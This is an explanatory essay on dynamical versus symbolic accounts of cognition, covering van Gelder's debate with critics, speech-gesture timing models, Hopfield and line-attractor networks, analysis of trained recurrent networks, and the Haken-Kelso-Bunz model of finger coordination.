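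Van Gelder replied that his own definition is narrower, because it requires distances between states to matter to behaviour, and that they do not matter in a typical Turing machine. Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn tried to show otherwise by defining the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps the machine needs to get from one to the other. The machine's behaviour then depends directly on distance, since each step takes it to a neighbouring state.

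Van Gelder answered that nobody could work out these distances without already knowing how the machine behaves, whereas the angle of a governor's arms can be measured first and used to predict what the arms will do. He amended his definition to require a distance that is independent of the behaviour. Another difficulty is that distance is normally the same in both directions, but a machine that gets from A to B in three steps may have no way to return to A.

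The amended definition separates two kinds of description, but one object can fit both, as the equation used earlier shows. With dx/dt = x − x³ + h and h = 0, the state rests at −1 ("off") or 1 ("on"). Setting h to 1 for three time units carries the state from −1 to beyond 1, and when h returns to 0 it settles at 1. Setting h to −1 for the same time takes it back. A pulse towards the side where the state already is has no lasting effect. If we ignore the exact value of x, a small table of rules describes the system completely: a positive pulse turns it on, a negative pulse turns it off, and otherwise it stays as it was. The system is a one-bit memory, and the table is as true of it as the differential equation is.

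The table holds only under certain conditions. A positive pulse that lasts one time unit moves the state from −1 to about −0.3, and the state then slides back, so the system stays off when it should be on according to the rule. One needs the equation to predict this failure.

The physicist James Crutchfield argued in his commentary that researchers should ask how much information about its past a dynamical system stores, and how it uses that information to produce its future behaviour. He thought that answering these questions, which are about computation, made the dispute between the two camps moot. Melanie Mitchell compared the dispute to one in evolutionary biology between theories of how organisms change and theories of how they are structured. She wrote that cognitive science also needs both, because theories of change tend to take for granted the information-bearing states that change,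 and theories of structure rarely explain how symbols arise or what drives them. *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (2004), a web notebook by a researcher trained in nonlinear dynamics, reaches a similar view in a postscript of January 2026. According to the postscript, symbol manipulation can emerge from continuous dynamics when one groups the states coarsely, but it would be very hard to find out whether the symbols of classical cognitive science emerge this way from the nervous system.

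Van Gelder accepted in 1998 that dynamical systems can compute, and said he opposed only the idea that cognition is *digital* computation. He thought that theories of emergent computation had not yet produced testable psychological models of particular abilities. That was a fair criticism at the time, but it concerns only how far the research had got. His answer to the original objection saves his hypothesis from being trivially true, but a person, like the one-bit memory, might still satisfy both hypotheses. He would have to show that the symbolic description of people fails often enough, and in important enough cases, for psychologists to do better without it.

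### A third contender

Chris Eliasmith (1996), in *The third contender*, doubted that there was a separate dynamical theory of cognition. He examined models that proponents had held up as examples. One was Christine Skarda and Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit's brain processes smells, which he found closely resembled a connectionist network with unusually complicated units. Skarda and Freeman themselves had written that it supported connectionist research. Another was James Townsend's model of motivation, in which an agent approaches something it wants, consumes it and loses interest. Townsend admitted that psychologists often had little idea what values to give the parameters of such models. Eliasmith concluded that a modeller who had to choose new values for each task might be adjusting the model to fit instead of predicting anything.

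Eliasmith's more general objection was that a collective variable, a single number summarising a huge system, cannot be traced back to a mechanism, whereas connectionists can trace behaviour to units and symbolic theorists can trace it to symbols. This is a real problem for a variable like "preference", which nobody can measure apart from the choices it is supposed to explain. The objection is weaker for relative phase, which an experimenter can read off a recording of two fingers. Eliasmith also argued that a model with no boundary between agent and environment would have to include the weather and billions of other brains. This goes too far, because dynamicists can be selective about what they model, just as astronomers leave most of the universe out of their models of the solar system.

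In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) criticized the claim that minds resemble the steam governor more than they resemble Turing machines. Turing's machine defines a class of systems precisely, and mathematicians can prove that other machines are equivalent to it. But the governor is a single physical device, and the claim gives no test for resemblance to it. Eliasmith also objected to calling connectionist models non-computational, since many connectionists describe their subject as the brain's computations.

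By 1998 van Gelder had supplied a definition and had counted connectionist models among the dynamical ones. This answered the complaint about the governor but strengthened the complaint that the approach was not new. Robert French and Elizabeth Thomas argued that if "connectionist" replaced "dynamical" throughout his article, the result could have appeared around 1990. The substitution works poorly for finger coordination, where the equations describe a pattern and contain no network, but their criticism is fair for much of the rest.

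### Giving symbols a clock

Symbolic theorists also have an answer to van Gelder's argument from the premise that cognition unfolds in real time. On one of two readings that Weiskopf distinguishes, the premise means that a person is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. The person's physical state does change that often, as chemicals diffuse between neurons and muscle fibres contract. But the person's thought may not, because many physical states may count as one cognitive state, just as many slightly different voltages count as a stored 1. Weiskopf adds that neurons send signals over long distances as all-or-nothing pulses, and that much of cognition consists in discarding detail. These points show that the dynamicist cannot simply assume a continuum of cognitive states, but they don't show that the brain uses symbols, since a discrete signal need not be part of a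 structured expression.

The premise could also mean that it matters how long cognitive processes take. Symbolic theorists can accept this and assign a duration to each basic operation. ACT-R, a theory of cognition that John Anderson and colleagues have developed as a computer program, does so. Its rules have the form "if the goal is this and memory holds that, do the following", and each takes about 50 milliseconds to apply. Retrieving a fact takes longer the less active the fact is in memory, following the equation T = F·e^(−A), where T is retrieval time, A is the fact's activation and F is a constant. If practice raises A by 0.7, retrieval time falls by about half. Three rules and one retrieval of 200 milliseconds would therefore take about 350 milliseconds, not counting the time for seeing and pressing a key.

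Dynamicists object that such numbers are chosen to fit the data. Weiskopf replies that they are no more arbitrary than other fitted parameters, and that evidence from other tasks can count against them. For example, a modeller who uses 50 milliseconds for mental arithmetic cannot then use 90 for reading. Newell added a biological constraint. If a neural circuit takes about 10 milliseconds to do anything useful, a simple response that takes a second can involve no more than about a hundred successive steps.

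Weiskopf's strongest example is decision field theory, which van Gelder had presented as a leading dynamical model. In this theory, preferences build up over time until one crosses a threshold. One parameter is how long a person spends comparing one pair of consequences before attending to the next. Jerome Busemeyer and Townsend, who created the theory, set that parameter by fitting it to data, as a symbolic modeller would.

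The psychologist Richard Heath offered evidence for the dynamical account. People who have to answer within half a second tend to accept a butterfly as a bird, but they stop making this mistake when given more time. Heath described this as a trajectory that passes near "bird" on its way to "insect". But a symbolic program that checks for wings before it checks for six legs would make the same mistake if someone interrupted it. At intermediate times, changes should be sudden if the symbolic account is right and gradual if the dynamical one is. ACT-R only partly supports the symbolic account, because its rules are discrete but the activations that determine its retrieval times are continuous.

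### The timing of speech

Speech is a good place to compare the two approaches, because it has units that look like symbols and movements whose timing can be recorded to within a few milliseconds. In the dynamical account that Catherine Browman and Louis Goldstein developed, the units of speech are gestures, such as closing the lips for *b* or raising the tip of the tongue for *t*. Elliot Saltzman and Kevin Munhall's task-dynamic model describes each gesture as a damped spring:

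m·d²x/dt² + b·dx/dt + k(x − x₀) = 0

For the consonant *b*, x is the distance between the lips and x₀ is the target distance. The stiffness k determines how strongly the gesture pulls the lips towards the target, m is the mass and b is the damping. Modellers usually set b to 2√(mk), the smallest value at which the spring reaches its target without overshooting. The target is then a point attractor.

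How long the movement takes depends on ω = √(k/m). If ω is 47 per second, lips that start 10 millimetres apart cover 95 per cent of the distance to closure in about 100 milliseconds. Lips that start 20 millimetres apart take the same time because they move twice as fast. The duration follows from the stiffness, so it does not have to be specified separately. In the full theory, coupled oscillators determine when each gesture begins, and a further process slows the gestures near the end of a phrase.

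Supporters of this account cite evidence from overlapping gestures. In X-ray recordings of a speaker saying "perfect memory" fluently, Browman and Goldstein found that the tongue still rose for the *t*, although listeners couldn't hear it because the lips had already closed for the *m*. A rule that deletes the symbol *t* would predict no such tongue movement. Speech errors provide similar evidence. When Goldstein, Marianne Pouplier and colleagues had people repeat "cop top" quickly, speakers often raised the back and the tip of the tongue together. If they had exchanged symbols, one gesture would have completely replaced the other.

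Alice Turk and Stefanie Shattuck-Hufnagel defend a symbolic alternative. In their account, a speaker first plans a sequence of abstract symbols that contain no information about time. In a second stage, the speaker selects the sounds that will convey the symbols and sets how long those sounds should last, and in a third, produces the movements. A general-purpose timekeeper, which people also use for tapping or catching, measures the durations.

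Their strongest evidence is that people time the end of a movement more precisely than its beginning. The spring model has trouble explaining this. It brings the lips to the same place from different starting positions, but a movement that begins 20 milliseconds late also ends 20 milliseconds late unless something changes the stiffness. A speaker who plans when the movement will end can compensate for a late start by moving faster.

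Turk and Shattuck-Hufnagel also cite languages in which vowel length distinguishes words. In Finnish, *tuli* means fire and *tuuli* means wind. Finnish speakers lengthen vowels at the end of an utterance, as English speakers do, but they do so less where further lengthening would blur such a contrast. This suggests that they keep track of the vowel's actual duration, which in the spring model is only a by-product. A third finding, that longer intervals vary more from one repetition to the next, is weaker evidence, because a noisy timekeeper would produce it but so would many dynamical processes in which noise builds up.

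The simple spring also reaches its highest speed too early. It does so at time 1/ω, which in the example is after 21 milliseconds, about a fifth of the way through the movement. Real lips and tongues usually reach their highest speed nearer the middle. Tanner Sorensen and Adamantios Gafos suggested in 2016 that the pull towards the target grows less than proportionally with distance, which makes the movement start more gently. Their equation represents this with an added term in the cube of the distance.

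Sam Kirkham tested such proposals in 2025 by inferring the equations from recordings of the tongue and lips. An algorithm started from a list of possible terms and kept the few needed to reproduce each movement. A linear spring was highly accurate, but about a third of the movements also required a nonlinear force. This is good evidence that a small family of equations can describe gestures. It bears less on the dispute about timekeeping, because these equations can also fit the smooth curve of a movement that a speaker plans to finish at a certain moment.

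Disturbing the movement is a more direct way to distinguish the accounts. Saltzman and colleagues reported in 1998 that when they briefly pulled a speaker's lower lip during a series of repeated syllables, later syllables stayed shifted in time instead of returning to the original schedule. A timekeeper unaffected by the lips would have restored the schedule. Turk and Shattuck-Hufnagel's account could still be right if their timekeeper receives feedback from the mouth, but the timekeeper would then be coupled to the movements it times.

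## The case that neural networks compute by their dynamics

James Crutchfield wanted researchers to ask how a dynamical system stores information about its past and what it does with it. Many neuroscientists now ask this about populations of neurons. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, call the approach "computation through dynamics" and start from a general equation:

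dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x lists the firing rates of all the neurons, u is the input from outside the population, and f depends on how the neurons are connected. An input puts the population in some state, the population then follows a trajectory determined by f, and the state it reaches determines the response. On this view, the trajectory from input to response is the computation, so a brain can both compute and be a dynamical system.

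### A memory with four units

The classic example is a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Each unit is in state 1 or −1 and connects to every other unit. Suppose a four-unit network stores the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The weight between two units is the product of their values in the pattern, so it is 1 if the values agree and −1 if they differ. To update a unit, the network multiplies the state of each other unit by the connecting weight and adds up the results. The unit becomes 1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

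Flipping the first unit damages the memory and gives (−1, 1, −1, −1). The rule then has these effects:

| Unit | State after the damage | Total input | State after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the first unit changes, which restores the pattern. Hopfield explained why this works by giving each state of the network an energy:

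E = −(sum over all pairs of units of weight × state × state)

In the damaged state, the three pairs that include the first unit each add 1 to the energy and the other three each subtract 1, so E = 0. In the restored state, all six pairs subtract 1, so E = −6. Whenever a unit changes to match its input, the energy falls by twice the size of that input, which here is 2 × 3 = 6. As long as the weights are the same in both directions and the units update one at a time, the energy never rises, so the network must eventually come to rest.

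The stored pattern is therefore an attractor, and its basin of attraction includes every version with one wrong unit. The pattern's mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1), is also an attractor. If the network starts with two wrong units, it can end in either attractor, depending on which unit updates first.

Recovering a whole memory from a damaged part is a computation, and this network does it without searching a list. Larger networks can store several patterns by adding the weights for each. Hopfield found that recall became poor beyond about 0.15 patterns per unit, or 15 patterns in a network of 100 units. Overloaded networks often settle into blends of stored patterns, much like the "leaks" that Alan Bundy described.

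### Holding a number

In the line attractor introduced earlier, feedback makes up for decay. With time measured in milliseconds, its equation becomes:

τ dr/dt = −r + w·r + input

The time constant τ measures how quickly activity fades without feedback. If τ is 100 milliseconds, r falls to 37 per cent of its value in that time. Feedback with gain w lengthens the time constant to τ/(1 − w). A gain of 0.9 therefore holds a value for about 1 second, and a gain of 0.99 for about 10 seconds.

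At 0.98 the memory lasts only 5 seconds, and at 1.01 the activity grows until the neurons cannot fire any faster. It is hard to see how a brain could keep its synapses accurate to one per cent, and theorists have proposed several ways to avoid this fine-tuning problem.

Alexei Koulakov and colleagues suggested in 2002 that an integrator could consist of many units that each have two stable states, like the one-bit memory described earlier, but switch at different levels of input. The total activity then rises in steps instead of smoothly, and hysteresis keeps it at its current step when the feedback is slightly off. The drawback is that the integrator doesn't record inputs too weak to switch any unit. Sukbin Lim and Mark Goldman proposed in 2013 that slow excitation and fast inhibition could balance each other, so that the feedback opposes change. This design still needs a balance, but losing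 some of both the excitatory and inhibitory neurons need not upset it.

Goldman had also shown that a network can retain a signal without a feedback loop. In a chain of units, each with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, a pulse given to the first unit peaks in the twenty-first after 2 seconds. Activity can't grow without limit, because it leaves at the end of the chain. But the strength of the links must still be accurate. If each of the 20 links is one per cent too weak, 82 per cent of the signal gets through, the same share that a loop with a gain of 0.99 retains after 2 seconds.

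Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, asked when each design is preferable. Their networks had to reproduce a number after a delay. When they penalised strong connections, the best network used one slowly fading pattern of activity, much like a line attractor. When they penalised activity instead, the best networks resembled chains with some feedback. These networks kept the signal small until shortly before they needed it, then amplified it, and they were the most sensitive to noise. A brain that keeps its firing low may therefore use a different kind of memory from one that keeps its connections weak.

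The chain-like networks also complicate the analysis of recordings, because the patterns of activity that varied most were not the ones that most influenced the output. Researchers often keep only the patterns that vary most, so in such a network they could discard the most influential ones.

### Finding attractors in a trained network

Hopfield and Goldman chose their networks' connections. Many researchers now instead train recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another. Training gives them a network that performs a task, but they don't know how it does so.

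In 2013 David Sussillo and Omri Barak published a method for finding a neural network's fixed points, where its state does not change, and its slow points, where its state barely changes. The researcher holds the connections and the input fixed, picks a state that the network visits, and calculates how fast the network would move away from it. A computer then adjusts the state to make this speed as small as possible. Repeating the search from many starting states produces a map of the fixed and slow points.

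A linear approximation around each fixed point then gives the rates at which small pushes grow or shrink. The equation dx/dt = x − x³ had one such rate at each point, −2 at either attractor and 1 at the unstable point between them. A network of 100 units has 100 rates at each point. If all are negative, the point is an attractor. If one is close to zero and the rest are well below it, the point may belong to a line attractor. A positive rate means that the state can escape in some direction. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to remember three bits, each set by pulses on its own input. The network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of bits, and unstable points between them that guided the state from one combination to another.

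In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) object that researchers have to choose how slow a slow point must be. A lenient threshold would also include the ghost of a vanished attractor, which cannot hold the network's state for long. They add that linear approximations are not valid around slow points.

### Motion or colour

The best-known use of the method is a study of how the brain switches between rules. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two macaques moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could require opposite answers under different cues. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the cued feature and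 only weakly on the other.

In recordings from prefrontal cortex, which covered 388 single neurons and 1,014 sites with several neurons each, motion evidence still moved the population's state when the monkey was judging colour. The recordings showed no sign that the brain blocks the irrelevant feature before it reaches the circuits that decide. However, the researchers recorded most of the neurons in different sessions and combined them, so the trajectories are averages. In one monkey, they also could not separate the effect of colour from that of the upcoming choice.

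They then trained a recurrent network on the same task and searched it for fixed points. Three variables are enough to show the mechanism they found, with c for choice, m for motion and k for colour:

dc/dt = a·m + b·k

dm/dt = −m + motion input

dk/dt = −k + colour input

Without input, m and k fade to zero and c keeps its value, so the c axis is a line attractor. When motion is relevant, a = 1 and b = 0, and a brief pulse that raises m to 0.2 leaves c higher by 0.2 once m has faded. When colour is relevant, a = 0 and b = 1, and the same pulse raises m just as much but doesn't change c. The irrelevant evidence therefore appears in the activity but has no lasting effect on the choice.

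Mante and colleagues call the list (1, a, b) the selection vector, because it determines how far a push in any direction eventually moves the state along the line. In the full network, the cue is a steady input that shifts activity into a different region of state space. The units respond differently there, which changes the selection vector. The same dynamical process therefore selects the relevant evidence and adds it up.

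### Other dynamics for the same task

A network could also keep a and b fixed and let the cue change the inputs. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) worked out that any network whose line attractor points the same way in both contexts uses one of three mechanisms or a mixture of them. The selection vector can change, as in the 2013 model. The input can change so that relevant evidence pushes the state directly along the choice axis. The input can also change in some other direction, in which case the effect on choice appears only as the activity settles.

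Pagan and colleagues, who included Mante and Sussillo, also found that the approximation used in 2013 could not have detected a change in the inputs. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 trained networks with a better approximation, and most still relied mainly on the selection vector. But they could also construct networks with any mixture of mechanisms, and all of these produced trajectories similar to the monkeys'. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) likewise found that two mechanisms fitted the monkey recordings equally well. The 2013 model is therefore one of several explanations for those recordings.

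To distinguish the mechanisms, Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a rapid series of sounds, depending on context. Brain activity in the two contexts should differ immediately after a sound if context changes the input directly, and gradually under the other mechanisms. The seven rats with recordings varied widely in how quickly the difference developed, although all performed well. The theory also predicts that when the difference develops slowly, context has too little time to change the effect of sounds just before the decision. The neural and behavioural measures were correlated as predicted (−0.73), which is good support for the theory, though seven animals is a small sample.

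In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) suspected that the trained networks agreed with one another because of how they were trained. They trained 40 networks on a version of the motion-or-colour task, varying the strength of the initial connections, and all 40 learned two lines of fixed points, one for each context. They then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to predict the first solution's activity. These networks also did the task, but they used oscillations and did not keep the running total on a line of slow points. Similar networks also stored three bits without fixed-point attractors.

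Ordinary training can produce networks that solve the same task in different ways. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found a handful of different dynamics among networks trained with identical settings. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks that had learned to switch between rhythms also differed internally, depending on their starting connections. Agreement among trained networks can therefore reflect the task or the training method, and is weak evidence that brains use the same solution.

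Even a single network can be described in two ways. Marraffa and colleagues, again including Mante, re-examined a 100-unit network trained on the 2013 task and described its dynamics using a curve along which the state moves slowly, instead of a line attractor. When evidence is present, this curve has two stable points, one for each choice, with an unstable point between them. The evidence enlarges the basin of the correct choice by shifting the unstable point, much as h does in the two-valley equation. The curve survives small changes in the network that would destroy a perfect line of fixed points. The monkeys saw the dots for only 750 milliseconds, so a network could do their task without being a perfect integrator.

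*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) compares recurrent networks, which have feedback loops, with feedforward networks, which don't. Three types of each learned to count clicks with almost equal accuracy. When they had to wait before answering, activity became more persistent after the decision in all three recurrent types than in any feedforward type. Without the wait, the two groups overlapped. The study also classed the activity recorded in animals' brains as mainly self-driven and that of five language models as mainly input-driven. That contrast is fragile, because both of the language models that were re-examined changed class when the analysis described their input with two numbers instead of eight.

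### Representation, learning and structure

van Gelder (1992), in *The Proper Treatment of Cognition*, credited Smolensky with the idea that connectionist networks are dynamical systems and that cognition is their movement through state space. But he complained that most connectionists ignored it, since they ran their networks for a step or two or looked at one layer at a time. Researchers who map a trained network's fixed points do study its whole trajectory. They differ from the radical dynamicists mainly because they keep representations. In the 2013 network, the position along the choice axis stands for the evidence so far, and the output depends on it.

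A radical dynamicist can reply that "evidence" is the researcher's label and that the equations work without it. This is reasonable for Watt's governor, which is always connected to the engine whose speed it regulates. It is less convincing for memory, because once the dots disappear, only the network's internal state carries the information needed to answer.

Spencer and Schöner (2003), in *Bridging the representational gap in the dynamic systems approach to development*, accepted representations for a similar reason, though they expected some fellow dynamicists to call it heresy. They imagine someone reaching for a coffee cup that is in plain view, among identical cups, or behind a stack of papers. The movement may be the same each time, but the person is less certain when the cups are identical and relies on memory when the cup is hidden. A theory that describes only the hand misses these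 differences. The hand also always has a position, whereas a person may have no target in mind, or may switch from a target on the far left to one on the far right without considering the places between. Spencer and Schöner therefore turned to dynamic field theory, where a stable peak can represent the target.

They thought that dynamicists and connectionists already agreed on much, including that abilities emerge step by step and that gradual processes can produce sudden change. They criticized connectionist models for neglecting stability, often replacing real time with steps of no particular length, and simplifying what the senses provide. Dynamic field models had already controlled robots with real sensors. But they admitted that connectionists were stronger on learning, for which dynamicists had no coherent theory. Yuko Munakata's connectionist network and a dynamic field model offer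 competing explanations of why infants reach to the wrong place.

Spencer and Schöner expected the two approaches to become indistinguishable within 20 years. Trained recurrent networks have partly met this expectation, since they learn and researchers analyse their stability. However, the 2013 network received motion and colour as ready-made numbers, so the criticism about the senses still applies. The usual training methods also bear little resemblance to learning in brains, so they show that a network can acquire certain dynamics but not how an animal acquires them. Spencer and Schöner also warned that a network able to learn any relation between inputs and outputs proves nothing by learning the one that a brain has learned.

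The disagreement with the symbolists is about structure. The network that stores three bits has some structure, because its eight stable states lie roughly at the corners of a cube, and changing one bit leaves the other two alone. Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks trained on many tasks reuse the same attractors and other dynamical parts across several of them. Structure can therefore develop through learning, without built-in symbols. But a bit in a fixed position is much simpler than a clause that can contain another clause, and reusing parts across practised tasks is easier than following a new rule. A person who has been judging the dots' colour can start judging their size after one sentence of instruction, whereas the 2013 network would need a new input and more training.

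## Do coordinated movements switch as bifurcation theory predicts?

Attractors are hard to verify in a brain but easier in Scott Kelso's finger task, because relative phase is simple to measure and a metronome sets the control parameter.

In the task, a person points both index fingers forward and wags them from side to side. In the antiphase pattern (a relative phase of 180 degrees), the fingers move in parallel, like windscreen wipers, so one moves towards the body's midline while the other moves away from it. In the in-phase pattern (0 degrees), both fingers move inward together and then outward together. Most people can manage either pattern at one cycle per second. If they start in antiphase and speed up, their fingers usually slip into the in-phase pattern, often near two cycles per second, and don't return to antiphase when they slow down again. If they start in phase, they stay in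 phase as they speed up.

Kelso (2021), in *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination*, recalls that the idea came from looking for a human counterpart to a pony's change from trot to gallop. He also cites a recent comparison of nine species of mammals and birds, which found that animals changed gait to avoid unsteady movement and that energy savings did not predict the change.

### The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model

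In 1985 Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz described the switch with a landscape:

V(φ) = −a cos φ − b cos 2φ

Here φ is the relative phase, V is the height of the landscape, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term alone would make one valley, at 0 degrees. The second alone would make two equal valleys, at 0 and 180 degrees. These are the simplest terms that repeat after a full cycle and stay the same when the two hands trade places. The relative phase slides downhill at a rate equal to the slope:

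dφ/dt = −dV/dφ = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Both sines are zero at φ = 0 and at φ = π (180 degrees), so both patterns are fixed points. As with the earlier equation, the slope of the right-hand side shows whether they are stable. That slope is −a cos φ − 4b cos 2φ. At φ = 0 it equals −a − 4b, which is always negative, so the in-phase pattern is always an attractor. At φ = π it equals a − 4b, which is negative only while b/a exceeds 0.25. (Some papers call these two expressions the curvature of V, but the curvature has the opposite sign, since the bottom of a valley curves upwards.)

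A small push away from antiphase therefore shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in 1/(4b − a) time units. With a = 1, that takes 1 unit at b = 0.5 and 5 units at b = 0.3:

| b (with a = 1) | Recovery time, antiphase | Recovery time, in phase | Distance from antiphase to the nearest ridge | Height of that ridge above antiphase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 71° | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.33 | 60° | 0.25 |
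| 0.30 | 5 | 0.45 | 34° | 0.017 |
| 0.26 | 25 | 0.49 | 16° | 0.0008 |

At b = 0.25, the two unstable points on either side of antiphase merge with the stable point there, leaving a single unstable point. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, classify this as a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation.

The equation does not explain why a faster pace lowers b/a. To explain this, Haken, Kelso and Bunz modelled each finger as a self-sustaining oscillator and coupled the two through differences in their positions and speeds. In Fuchs and Kelso's derivation, b is proportional to the square of the amplitude of the fingers' swings. People make smaller swings as they speed up, so b falls while a rises.

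Leise and Cohen (2005), in *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, found that this deeper model's oscillators take many cycles to change pattern, whereas real hands take two or three, although adding noise speeds the model up. They also regard the choice of coupling as an open problem. Reducing the two oscillators to one equation for φ assumes that the size of the swings stays constant. When Avitabile, Słowiński and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond in-phase and anti-phase coordination in a model of joint action*, dropped that assumption, they found further stable patterns, including one whose relative phase could take almost any value, depending on the parameters. Without practice, people's fingers settle into only two patterns, so the full model needs more evidence about which parameter values are realistic.

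### Slower recovery and larger fluctuations

Haken, Kelso and Bunz designed their equation to reproduce the one-way switch, so the switch is not evidence for the equation. Fuchs and Kelso make the same point and base their case on other predictions.

Hysteresis is the weakest of these tests for two-finger movements. The model predicts that people moving in phase will stay in phase as they slow down, because the in-phase valley never disappears, but that would also happen if the in-phase pattern were simply easier. Movements of a single arm provide a stricter test. In one experiment, people flexed and extended the wrist and elbow together at 1.25 cycles per second while turning the forearm in 20-degree steps. They switched pattern whichever way they turned the forearm, but at an angle that depended on the direction.

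The model also predicts critical fluctuations. Kelso, John Scholz and Gregor Schöner reported in 1986 that relative phase became more variable as people in antiphase approached the switch. Zaal, Bingham and Schmidt (2000) note that antiphase is the more variable pattern even at slower paces. Typical values from the early experiments were a = 1 and b = 0.5 per second, with a noise strength of 0.25 in the same units. With these values, the usual formula for small fluctuations gives a standard deviation of about 20 degrees in antiphase and 12 degrees in phase. At b = 0.3 the formula gives 45 degrees in antiphase, but the nearest ridge is then only 34 degrees away, so most people should switch before b/a reaches 0.25.

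Stronger noise at fast paces could also make relative phase more variable, so in 1987 Scholz, Kelso and Schöner briefly disturbed one finger and timed how long relative phase took to recover. Recovery took longer as the switch approached, a result that *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning* (Zanone and Kelso, 1992) lists among the model's confirmed predictions. Together, the greater variability and slower recovery are good evidence that antiphase loses stability gradually before people abandon it. Kelso's group did most of this early work, with few participants.

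Similar changes appear in brain activity. Wallenstein, Kelso and Bressler (1995) recorded brain activity from the scalps of people who moved a finger between the beats of a metronome. As the metronome sped up, they slipped into moving on the beats. Relative phase fluctuated more before the switch, both in the finger's timing and in the brain signals.

Kelso (2012), in *Multistability and metastability*, describes an experiment by Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues, who applied magnetic pulses to brain areas involved in preparing movements. The pulses switched people from antiphase to in-phase movement but never the other way. The model predicts this asymmetry because, at b = 0.5, the barrier out of the in-phase valley is 2.25 high, nine times the 0.25 barrier out of the antiphase valley. Kelso also reports a brain-imaging study by Kelly Jantzen and colleagues, in which several areas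 became more active as antiphase grew less stable. These areas showed no such change when people moved in phase at the same paces, so pace alone cannot explain the extra activity.

### Switching on purpose and holding on

In all these experiments people let their fingers switch by themselves. Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988), in *Dynamics Governs Switching Among Patterns of Coordination in Biological Movement*, asked whether the stability of the patterns affects how people switch deliberately. Four people followed a metronome for ten cycles, continued without it for ten more, and changed pattern when they heard a tone. Switching from in phase to antiphase took about twice as long as the reverse.

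To model this, Kelso and colleagues added intention to the landscape as a third term, −c cos(φ − ψ), where ψ is the intended relative phase and c is the strength of the intention. They took a, b and the noise from their earlier experiments and chose c so that switches lasted roughly as long as real ones. The model then switched to the in-phase pattern in 0.41 seconds on average and to antiphase in 0.85 seconds. Since they fitted c to the overall duration, the model's success is in predicting the ratio between the two directions.

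The same term can also describe a person's intention to remain in antiphase. The slope at antiphase then becomes a − 4b − c, and the pattern is stable while 4b + c exceeds a. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the critical value of b falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so the person should be able to keep the pattern going at a faster pace.

Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, tested this by raising a metronome from 1 to 3 beats per second in steps of 0.25. They told people either to let the pattern change if it started to or to try their best to keep it. Of the eight people they analysed, three never left antiphase under either instruction. The other five switched between 1.50 and 2.25 cycles per second when told to let the pattern change. When told to keep it, three of these five prevented the switch and two delayed it, one from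 1.75 to 2.25 and the other from 1.50 to 2.50 cycles per second.

People moved about 7 per cent faster than the metronome when holding on to the pattern and 3.5 per cent faster when letting it go, so a slower pace does not explain their success in holding it. The apparatus confined each finger to a horizontal plane, so they also could not steady the pattern by adding movements in other directions, a strategy that Fink, Foo and colleagues describe.

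Everyone did the letting-go trials first, once in each pattern, and then the holding-on trials. In preliminary tests, people who began by holding on found it extremely hard to let go afterwards, and none of them switched cleanly. Dechaux and colleagues had a good reason to fix the order, but doing so means practice may account for part of the effect. The word "spontaneous" is also doubtful, since the three people who never switched may have been holding on without meaning to.

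The study's more surprising claim is that deliberately maintaining a pattern makes movement noisier. At the fastest paces, relative phase varied much more when people maintained antiphase than when they let themselves switch. But those who switched were by then in the steadier in-phase pattern, so this comparison is weak evidence about intention. Dechaux and colleagues therefore also compared antiphase with antiphase, using the square root of stability divided by noise. This figure was 1.77 just before people switched spontaneously and 1.20 when they maintained antiphase at faster paces. If the noise had been the same in both cases, antiphase would have been less than half as stable when maintained as it was just before a spontaneous switch. They infer that intention both strengthens the attractor and increases the noise.

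That inference depends on the model and on data from five people. A person who notices each slip and corrects it slightly too late would also produce large swings, even if noise did not increase. At 3 cycles per second, a finger reverses direction every 167 milliseconds, which leaves little time for corrections.

### Programs and clocks

The traditional alternative is that the brain stores movement patterns as motor programs and selects the one it needs. On this account, the in-phase program replaces the antiphase one when the pace passes some limit, which Fuchs and Kelso compare to an automatic gearbox. This does not imply that recovery should slow down before the switch. A program theorist could add that the brain corrects errors less well at high speed, but would then have to explain why the antiphase pattern is affected so much more than the in-phase pattern at the same pace.

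Fuchs and Kelso also argue that people who have learned to write by hand can write legibly with a foot, using entirely different muscles. This ability counts against a program that lists commands to particular muscles. It is much less of a problem for a program that specifies the shapes of letters, and supporters of programs have long cited it as evidence for such abstract programs.

Dechaux and colleagues offer their own result as a further objection. They argue that if intention works by suppressing errors, trying to hold a pattern should make it less variable. But program theories also allow for delayed feedback, and many researchers who favour internal models assume that stronger motor commands are noisier. The finding counts against a simple program theory in which all noise comes from outside, but it doesn't rule out these other theories.

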